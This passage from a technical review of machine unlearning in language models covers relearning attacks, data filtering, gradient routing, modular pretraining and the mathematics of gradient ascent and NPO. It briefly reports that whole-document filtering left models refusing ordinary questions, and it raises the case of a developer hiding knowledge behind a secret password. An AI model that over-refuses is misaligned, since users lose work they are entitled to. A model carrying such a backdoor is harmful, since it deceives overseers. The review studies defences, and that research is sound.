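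Their follow-up experiment is more suggestive. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it memorised them, then used the copy to find a string. That string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Information may well have passed from the copy into the string. But the original model already knew some biology, so the string might also have helped it use what it knew.

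Feng and colleagues recommend tests that add as little information as possible. One way is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that don't follow from them. If the model recalls the others, the retraining can't have supplied them. This works only if the facts are independent, and the Phi-1.5 result shows how easily questions in the same set can share clues.

### Comparing the cost of relearning

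A more general repair, already part of the recovery tests that Yoon and colleagues ask for, is to compare how much training the knowledge takes to return with how much a model that never had it would need. Let C(θ) be the amount of training that brings a model θ to a chosen score on the forgotten material, using the most effective attack available. The criterion is then

C(unlearned model) / C(reference model) ≥ 1

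A ratio well below 1 means that the unlearned model has a head start, probably because its weights still contain something useful. The reference model sets how much retraining an unlearned model should withstand, so the tester does not have to choose. Most of Yang and Yeung's retrained references failed a fixed recovery threshold, which shows why this comparison is necessary.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment shows that testing resistance to recovery can detect capabilities that testing outputs misses. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities in both languages until the difference was close to zero, so its outputs showed no more knowledge of Korean than the reference's. When they trained both models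 on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

These models were tiny, and half of the bilingual model's training data was in the forget set, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models. But the copying was near-perfect, so poor suppression is unlikely to explain the fast relearning. The result also bears on the retraining standard, because Yoon and colleagues left open whether to measure distance from the retrained model in weights or behaviour. Matching behaviour is evidently not enough for a model with public weights.

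Lee and colleagues also show that the criterion can be met. Their method first suppresses the unwanted ability, then damages the weights by mixing in random noise, and then trains the damaged model to copy the suppressed model's outputs. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. In their essay, the same team doubt that a method using much less compute would work. They suggest that the compute needed to remove an ability is proportional to how much of the model's learned structure has to change, and that suppression may be enough against a weaker adversary.

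The ratio depends on both the attack and the data, however. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when they came in the same format as the data used for unlearning, so a tester who picks the wrong format may overestimate how many are needed. *UNO* (2025) tried a short relearning attack on image generators that had forgotten a class of pictures. Every treated model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each result comes from a single run, but we clearly can't assume that a method that passes on one dataset will pass on another.

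Researchers also disagree about whether ratios well above 1 are desirable. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to maximize the delay, and proves bounds on it for bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, though neural networks generally don't have such losses. Extra delay seems useful when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. For private data, the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) warns that a value far above 1 on the Anamnesis Index, a version of this ratio, may reflect large weight changes that make the data easier for an attacker to find.

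Slow relearning can also mislead because a developer could make the weights resist fine-tuning while leaving the knowledge in place, available to anyone with a secret password. The ratio would then be high even though the knowledge remained. Testing how fast the model learns unrelated material would reveal general resistance to training, but not resistance confined to the topic it was meant to forget. A low ratio is therefore better evidence that knowledge remains than a high ratio is that it has gone.

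Even a perfect ratio doesn't make a model safe to release, because the reference model may also be easy to teach. Casper and colleagues note that some models resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear whether attackers would struggle to find suitable training data. Siddiqui and colleagues think that making relearning harder is worthwhile anyway, since most attackers have limited resources. That is plausible for a skill that takes a lot of scarce material to teach, but much less so for a few facts that anyone can look up. Researchers could measure how much protection complete removal gives by training models of increasing size without a given body of knowledge and recording how much data and compute each one needs to learn it. If those amounts fall steeply as models grow, even complete removal will protect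 open-weight models less and less.

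## The view that removal must be prepared during training

Several groups have trained models without certain knowledge and measured how hard it is to put back. Most of them think it is too late to remove knowledge after training. They want developers to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start, or to confine it to a part of the network that can be deleted later.

Rathi and Radford (2026) observe in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining, the long first round of training on general text, instills abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly brings them out in a usable form. Removing one ability afterwards means separating it from weights that serve many others. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training, and often fewer, have consistently undone safeguards added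 after pretraining. Lee and colleagues' method did resist relearning, but it took more than half the compute of retraining. The claim that it is "too late" to remove an ability after pretraining is therefore better read as a claim about the compute required than about what is possible.

### Leaving the text out

The simplest preparation is data filtering, which removes text on the unwanted subject before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues tried it on the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover, with a filter that has two stages:

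1. A keyword search. Another language model listed key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92% of the documents had too few matches to need a closer look and went straight into the training data.
2. A classifier. A small language model, fine-tuned on documents with known labels, read the rest and rejected those that it rated as probably containing the unwanted knowledge.

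Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search caught, 8.4% of the main training data. When the filtered models rated each possible answer without being shown the others, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

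O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no hidden biology knowledge to recover.

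This protection is small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) puts the cost of one such attack at about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, though published papers on many subjects would cost an attacker much less.

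The apparent strength of filtering also depends on the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered billion-parameter model needed only 100,000 tokens, compared with the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their contents.

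Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing the knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. Gradient ascent easily wrecks a finished model, but here ordinary training resumes immediately and can repair much of the damage to other abilities. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the number only to 150,000. Suppression during training clearly adds protection, though 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty novels.

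### The trouble with labels

A filter can only remove the hazardous documents it recognises, and O'Brien and colleagues' filter catches most of them by flagging documents broadly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that their classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest is useful text that the model is never trained on.

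Rathi and Radford reduce this waste by filtering individual tokens, so that a mostly harmless document loses only its medical passages. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. This advantage for document filtering was far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over other methods.

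However, when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, though this somewhat reduced general performance. Accurate labels may also become harder to obtain. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling.

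### Keeping the knowledge in one place

Gradient routing (Cloud et al., *Gradient Routing*, 2024) is meant to make labeling errors less damaging. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, and a zero in the mask stops the corresponding weights from learning from that example. If virology text changes only certain weights, deleting those weights should remove most of what the model learned from it.

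Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which sets aside a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, this was one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each position separately. Training follows three rules:

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
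|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Only those set aside |
| Labelled as another subject | Only the general ones | Only the general ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule prepares the model to work without the set-aside weights, which the developer sets to zero when training ends.

Under the third rule, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject can change the general weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much of this effect remains after deletion, using a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so the lasting effect was equivalent to training on less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If a filter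 had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

The proposed explanation is that the labelled Spanish makes the set-aside weights good at Spanish early on, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly strengthens the same weights. Gradient measurements partly support this. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the set-aside weights than English text. But the general weights received changes of similar size from both languages, so the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these models was far smaller than any useful chatbot.

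In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on biology until it matched a model trained on all the data. The model with masked gradients needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens to catch up, whereas a model treated with RMU needed 50 steps and 13 million tokens. Those 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole training set, so it seems unlikely that the model with masked gradients had retained much biology.

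Models trained on filtered text took almost as long, 325 or 350 steps depending on how strict the filter was. So the advantage of masking over filtering is that it tolerates bad labels, but the model needs about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

### One module for each subject

Filtering and a single set-aside area each produce a model that either knows a subject or doesn't. But a hospital may need a model that knows virology, while a bank needs one that knows cybersecurity. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to serve both from one training run with a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

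GRAM adds several groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group for each subject. The groups for one subject, taken across all the layers, form a module. If E₁ stands for the general neurons in a layer and E₂ to E_N for the modules' neurons, the layer turns its input h into

m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each layer had 6,400 general neurons and 640 for each subject.

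When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general neurons and the virology module to make predictions. Training always updates the virology module on this text, but updates the general weights only some of the time. On general text, training always updates the general weights and occasionally switches on a random module, so that general performance won't depend on which modules are present. After training, the developer can keep or delete each module. With four subjects, this allows 2⁴ = 16 configurations, which would require 16 separately trained models if the developer used filtering instead.

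Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, though, they still learned from about half of those batches, because freezing them more often would have made the model worse at virology even with the module on. Nothing in the design guarantees that deleting the module works as well as filtering the training data, so the case for GRAM depends on the experiments.

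The GRAM experiments measure performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a given kind of text as well as the tested model does. On a collection of children's stories, a small GRAM model scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic it was meant to forget, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Scores for forgotten topics don't fall to zero because training on any story helps a model predict the others.

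GRAM also performed nearly as well as filtering on the four realistic subjects. Roland and colleagues compared both with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forgotten text. MaxEnt suppressed the subjects well at first, but fine-tuning on half a million tokens mostly reversed the suppression. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the forgotten subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). This is consistent with Shilov and colleagues' finding on imperfect labels.

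A simpler method did equally well in the main test. It trains a general model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. The adapters interfered with one another when Roland and colleagues switched on several at once, and they were no better than filtering when labels were missing. But a developer who has good labels and needs only one subject at a time has little reason to prefer GRAM, especially since the frozen model never learns from text labelled as unwanted.

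Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and as the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. However, the larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, as the team notes in its blog post. The recovery test also became easier to pass, because it always used half a million tokens while the original training data grew with the model.

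### What preparation leaves out

A developer has to choose the subjects before training. If a new danger becomes apparent a year later, the model has no module for it. If a subject overlaps heavily with useful knowledge, there may be no method that can separate the two. GRAM also makes training, which is already expensive, more complex. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on it, has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues tested only how well the models predicted text, and they don't yet know whether the separation survives the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

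A capable model may also acquire knowledge that its developer tried to leave out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they worry that it could become less effective in much larger models that can learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. A model that reasons well might also work out some missing facts from general science, which nobody would want to remove.

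Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a document that someone supplies, as O'Brien and colleagues confirmed with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. A safeguard added after training, called circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's activations on biology text. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can search for a document could also read it without the model. That point is reassuring when one abstract contains the answer, but much less so when someone needs to find and combine fifty papers.

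Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made models easier to control, even though a filtered model may not recognise a dangerous question. Models that had never seen medical terms learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as unfiltered models, and still answered ordinary ones. After whole-document filtering, though, the model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

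### Deletion requests that arrive later

Preparing for a few dangerous subjects does little for a person who asks a company to delete their data after training, because the company can't build a module for everyone who might ask. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to prepare for such requests in a different way. They described it in *Machine Unlearning*, a 2019 paper with the same title as the survey mentioned earlier.

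SISA divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Each shard is further divided into slices. The developer adds these to training one at a time, saving a copy of the model before each addition. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before the slice with that record was added, and retrains from there without the record. The other models don't need retraining because they were never trained on it. The models' outputs are combined by vote to produce an answer.

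The resulting system has the same distribution as a SISA system never trained on the record, so it meets the strictest form of retrain equivalence. Nobody has to identify dangerous subjects in advance or test whether the record's influence is gone.

But the savings shrink as requests accumulate. With S shards, K requests at random will on average affect

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

of them. With 20 shards, that is about 7 shards for 8 requests and 17 for 39. This fits the results. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards and found SISA 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Splitting the data also weakens the individual models. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses. Starting from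 models already trained on other images recovered much of that loss. A language model would probably suffer too if each part learned from only a twentieth of the text.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models by sharing only a frozen model trained on public text. Each owner of private data trains an extra module alongside this model, and a small router selects which modules process each token. The models have up to 37 billion parameters, and adding the modules improved average performance by 41% over the public model alone. Removing an owner's module removes that owner's data completely, because no other weights learned from it. GRAM can't guarantee this, since its general weights also learn from the restricted subjects.

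FlexOlmo would suit a newspaper that withdraws its whole archive. The newspaper would have to retrain its module to delete a single article. FlexOlmo would not help a person whose address appears in the public text.

### Whether the protection grows with the model

Results so far differ on the effect of model size, partly because researchers measure different things. With filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's models needed less medical text to catch up as model size increased, from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at a billion. With suppression during training, the amount rose from 390,000 tokens to 2.1 million. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training.

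Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They trained these models without viral proteins and then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. Larger models took more compute to recover, but even the largest, with 3 billion parameters, cost at most about $80 to restore. Part of the increase arises because larger models take more compute to run. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, model size grew almost fivefold and the compute needed for recovery rose three- to sixfold, so the amount of data needed may hardly have changed.

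Relearning tests on filtered models of increasing size could settle the question, but the models would need to reach commercial size. Researchers would also need to record how much further training each one needs to reach two scores on difficult questions: the score of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a fixed score that would worry a biosecurity expert. The first target shows how completely the knowledge is missing. The second matters more for safety, because a large model could score far below its unfiltered counterpart and still have enough knowledge to be dangerous.

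The models should also learn to reason at length and to search for documents, which none of the models in these experiments did. Researchers could then give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same long research tasks, with and without search. If search closes the gap between the two models, leaving knowledge out of the weights offers little protection on subjects with a public literature. A gap that persisted with search and grew with model size would be the best evidence yet for preparing removal during training.

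## What gradient updates forget

Most current models have no separate module to delete, so nearly all methods of removing knowledge from them rely on gradient updates. The effect of one small update is easy to calculate, but the combined effect of hundreds on a deep network is much harder to predict. Several recent theories try to explain parts of it.

### One small step

Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on a forget example, a list with one number per weight. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights by η g_f, where η is the learning rate. For a small change, the loss on any other example x changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

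ΔL_x ≈ g_x · (η g_f) = η (g_x · g_f)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the loss on x rises along with the loss on the forget example. If they are perpendicular, the loss on x stays the same, and if they point in opposite directions, it falls.

If a model has two weights, a forget gradient of (1, 0), a retain gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient ascent on the forget loss raises that loss by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The same step raises the retain loss by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is 60% as much.

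A developer can protect the retained example by first subtracting the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. That part is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which leaves (0.64, −0.48). A step in this direction changes the retain loss by 0.1 × (0.384 − 0.384) = 0, but raises the forget loss by only 0.064. Part of the shortfall comes from the corrected step being shorter, and stretching it to the original length brings the rise to 0.08.

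Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, show that no other direction does better. They treat the dot product of the two gradients as a measure of how hard unlearning is, and ask when a step of length R can raise the forget loss by an amount Q without raising the retain loss. It can't if

g_r · g_f > ‖g_r‖ √(‖g_f‖² − Q²/R²)

where ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. In the example both gradients have length 1 and R is 0.1. For Q = 0.08 the right-hand side is 0.6, exactly the dot product. If the developer insists on 0.09, the retain loss has to rise by about 0.02, whatever the direction.

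This calculation holds for only one small step, because the step changes both gradients. The retain gradient is also usually an average over many examples, so an average change of zero may combine gains on some with losses on others. The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so an update on one wording of a fact affects another wording only as far as their gradients overlap. This may be part of the reason why Yang and Yeung's treated models still retained forgotten facts in other wordings.

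Related skills probably overlap a great deal. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to make a small mathematics model forget counting and probability, geometry, and number theory. Gradient ascent on all the weights greatly reduced the model's score on those subjects, but also reduced its score on other kinds of mathematics by more than ten points. With a retain loss added, the model kept its other skills but still solved 44 of 150 problems in the unwanted subjects, compared with 45 before unlearning.

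### Why ascent doesn't stop

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, a step of gradient ascent lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − p. The reduction is 99 times larger when p is 0.01 than when p is 0.99, so ascent acts slowly on a well-learned fact and fastest once the model rarely produces it. In ordinary training, by contrast, updates shrink as the probability of the correct token approaches 1.

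Gradient ascent also never finishes, because it minimises log p, which has no lower bound. Log p is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) adds that the objective penalises one answer without specifying which answer should replace it.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, prove that if gradient ascent drives the loss towards infinity, the logits also grow without limit. Then either the last layer's weights grow without limit or the signals entering that layer do, in which case its gradients can too. The proof covers pure ascent in a plain feedforward network, but in their experiments with language models, the weights of the feedforward layers grew excessively even with a retain loss. They prevent this growth by training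 small adapters and passing the adapters' weights through a bounded function, such as a sine. The developer still has to decide when the model has forgotten enough.

### How NPO weakens the push

NPO deals with both problems by changing the loss. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to the whole forgotten answer, and p₀ the probability before unlearning. Zhang and colleagues minimise the average over the forget set of

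L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient used in ascent multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Suppose the model gave the answer a probability of 0.8 before unlearning. The weight w then falls as follows:

| Probability now | w with β = 1 | w with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
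| 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

With β = 1, the push has nearly vanished by the last row. With β = 0.1, it has lost only a third of its strength. At that setting, w doesn't fall to 0.1 until the answer is several trillion times less probable than at the start. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a 20-token answer reaches that point if each token becomes only a little over four times less probable. Still, NPO with a small β is close to ordinary ascent for much of a run. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) observed this in a small image classifier in *Loss is Not Behavior*, where NPO with β = 0.1 behaved like ascent with a retain loss and a different weighting.

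Zhang and colleagues also prove how much the fading matters in logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. The distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 therefore multiplies the distance by ten under ascent but adds only a constant under NPO, so NPO slows the drift without stopping it. The proof requires forget examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and biographies written to the same template don't meet that condition.

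### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities have to sum to one, so lowering the probability of the forgotten answer raises the total probability of the others. A step of gradient ascent raises the score of each wrong token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely wrong token gains the most.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to three cities, and the developer wants to suppress the first. One large step changes their scores by −0.9, +0.6 and +0.3, which makes the new probabilities about 0.03, 0.71 and 0.26. The second city gains more probability than the first loses, and the third becomes less likely even though the developer wasn't trying to suppress it.

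Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They introduced it to explain why direct preference optimization, which trains a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, makes even the preferred answers less likely if it runs too long. Squeezing is strongest when the penalised answer is already improbable. If the first city had started at 0.9, both rivals would have gained. Ascent keeps pushing an answer's probability down long after the answer has become improbable, so much of the training happens where squeezing is strongest.

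This may explain replies such as "running running running". Once one token has most of the probability at every position, the model will mostly repeat it. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), links squeezing to this kind of repetition in preference training, and treats NPO's fading weight as one of several ways to limit squeezing.

Squeezing also makes a match with the reference model unlikely, because the probability goes to whichever wrong answer the original model already favoured, and the reference model may spread its guesses differently. However, the mathematics describes a single update. The thesis also assumes that the similarities between examples, as the model represents them, change slowly during fine-tuning, and it simplifies the structure of the network. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* warns that other parts of the training,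 such as a retain loss, may alter the pattern over a whole run.

### When the two sets of data depend on each other

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that ascent often pushes in the wrong direction altogether. The clearest case is a forget set F chosen at random. A model retrained without F has never seen those examples, so they are like any other test data, and its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most

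2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

If 1,000 forgotten examples were drawn independently from the same distribution as new data, a model retrained without them should be about as accurate on them as on new data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A retrained model that is 90% accurate on new data is therefore very likely to be about 90% accurate on the forgotten data. An unlearning method that drives this accuracy towards zero moves the model away from the retrained one.

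The same thing happens in logistic regression with chosen examples. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w, and every example, retained or forgotten, is evidence for a positive w. Training minimises the average of e^(−w) over the examples plus a penalty of 0.05w² on large weights, which gives w ≈ 1.75. Retraining on any part of the data gives the same value because every example contributes the same loss, so unlearning should leave w unchanged. But if descent on the retained examples is combined with equally weighted ascent on the forgotten ones, the two averages cancel, and the remaining penalty drives w to zero. Giving ascent a tenth of the weight reduces the error, but w still moves away from the correct value, to about 1.68.

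In larger versions of this problem, retraining can raise a weight slightly while descent-ascent lowers it, so even the first step does harm and stopping early doesn't help. Further training on the retained data doesn't always repair the damage either. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct an example with 14 data points, four of them in one spot, and use descent-ascent to make a network with two weights forget two of those four. The ascent on those two cancels the descent on the other two, so the network trains as if all four were missing. The best dividing line then classifies only 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, whereas a retrained model gets 11. The network settles in a separate local minimum of the loss, which ordinary fine-tuning can't leave.

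These proofs rely on very simple data, but experiments with image classifiers gave similar results. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones, for many settings and forget sets. Most runs either hardly changed the network or broke it. For one forget set, a few runs did better, but they used about 25% as much compute as retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

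All of this matters less to developers who aren't trying to match the retrained model. For them, dependence between the two sets is a problem only because it damages knowledge the model should keep.

### Models that return to where they started

Some attempts at unlearning fail because the model barely changes. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) explain this using linear stability, which describes whether a system returns to its resting point, here the trained model, after a small disturbance.

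Consider one weight, displaced slightly from its trained value. Let h_r and h_f be the curvatures of the retain and forget losses, meaning how quickly their gradients grow as the weight moves away, and let α be the share of the update devoted to forgetting. Each step multiplies the displacement by

1 − η(1 − α)h_r + ηα h_f

With both curvatures at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, α = 0.4 gives a factor of 0.98, so the displacement shrinks at every step and the model returns to where it started. With α = 0.6 the factor is 1.02, and the model moves away from that point. If the retain loss has no curvature in some direction, the factor exceeds 1 for any α above zero, so forgetting is easiest in directions that the retained data do not constrain.

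Real training uses random batches of examples, and the resulting noise can also drive a model away from its resting point. Chang and Khanna derive thresholds that account for this noise. The thresholds depend on coherence, their term for how closely the curvatures of different examples align. When retained and forgotten examples are highly coherent, the two parts of the update largely cancel and the model stays where it is.

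The theory implies that memorisation can make examples easier to forget. Chang and Khanna analyse a two-layer image network whose inputs combine a shared signal with noise specific to each image. If the signal is weak, the network has to memorise the noise. The examples then have less in common, so each is easier to forget. This fits the intuition that a model can forget an odd fact about one person more cleanly than a rule illustrated by thousands of documents.

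Two assumptions limit how well the theory applies to language models. It counts unlearning as successful whenever the weights drift without limit from their trained values, though this also happens when a model collapses into gibberish. It also assumes that the gradient of every example is zero in the trained model, in which case the dot-product relation predicts no change from the first step and the outcome depends entirely on curvature. This assumption may nearly hold for a model fine-tuned on 200 biographies until it has memorized them, but not for one trained on trillions of tokens, many of which it still predicts badly.

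### A push that fades too soon

The fading push that protects NPO from collapse may also leave forgotten facts within easy reach. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measure how close a fact is to returning by its margin:

margin = log(probability of the correct token) − log(probability of its strongest rival)

If a model gives the correct answer, "Kuwait", a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.5, the margin (the natural log of their ratio) is −3.2. Yin and colleagues measured the margin at the position in each answer where the model was least certain, and compared it with the reference model's. They ran 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama, using TOFU's fictitious authors. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin was still above the reference model's when unlearning stopped. In the other, the model had also lost its general abilities.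 Fine-tuning on 20 of the forgotten examples then restored much of the rest, and the margin at which a method had stopped predicted how easily they were restored.

One explanation is that the gradient of a loss such as NPO shrinks as the forgotten answer becomes improbable. Meanwhile, the retain loss keeps pushing that answer's probability back up, because the retained biographies share phrases and sentence patterns with the forgotten ones. Once the two gradients balance, more training doesn't make the answer any less probable.

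The proof itself is short. A rival can have at most the probability that the correct token leaves over, so for a correct token with probability p

margin ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

If p is 0.02, the margin can't be below −3.9, so it can't reach a reference model's margin of −6. The proof then needs the retain loss to keep the right-hand side, on average, above some fixed level. Yin and colleagues argue that it does when the push fades, but they assume it for RMU and ascent with a retain loss, where the push doesn't fade. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the measured probabilities were high enough to confirm the result without this assumption. The pattern is well documented on this one benchmark, but its explanation is established for only some of the methods.

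Their remedy adds a loss whose gradient depends on how far the margin still is above the reference, so it doesn't fade as the answer becomes improbable. After the same fine-tuning attack, the average overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten text was 0.18 instead of 0.41, though the models also did somewhat worse on retained material. But the margins kept falling past the reference. For the smallest Llama, they ended about 31 units below it on average, and each unit is a factor of 2.7. A model that had never read the biographies would not rank the correct answers so low. This may be acceptable for keeping dangerous knowledge out of reach, but it doesn't match a retrained model.

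### Deletion that needs new features

All of these theories describe unlearning as weakening something. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows that weakening may not be enough, because a retrained model can have features (internal patterns it uses to make predictions) that the original model never learned.

Two models that give identical answers can diverge after the same training step if they represent the input differently. Suppose one model represents an input by the number 1 and multiplies it by a final weight of 1, while another represents it by 2 and multiplies it by 0.5. Both output 1. If a gradient step lowers the output by changing only the final weight, the second model's weight changes twice as much, because the gradient is proportional to the representation. The model then multiplies that change by 2, so its output falls four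 times as far, to 0.6 when the first model's falls to 0.9. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that unless the two models' representations have the same structure, a single update of the last layer on some example will make their answers differ.

They then construct a case in which unlearning requires the model to learn a new feature. Every example has an easy clue that predicts its label and a harder clue, the product of two inputs, that predicts the label in the retained data and its opposite in the forgotten data. The forgotten examples can be very few, but their values for the harder clue are large enough to cancel its usefulness in the data as a whole. A model trained on all the data therefore uses only the easy clue, while a model retrained without the forgotten examples relies mostly on the harder one.

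Training on random labels for the forgotten examples never gives the first model the second model's balance of features, even with further training on the retained data. Gradient ascent does, but under some conditions it takes almost as long as retraining. The network in this proof has only five weights and the data are carefully balanced, so the proof shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

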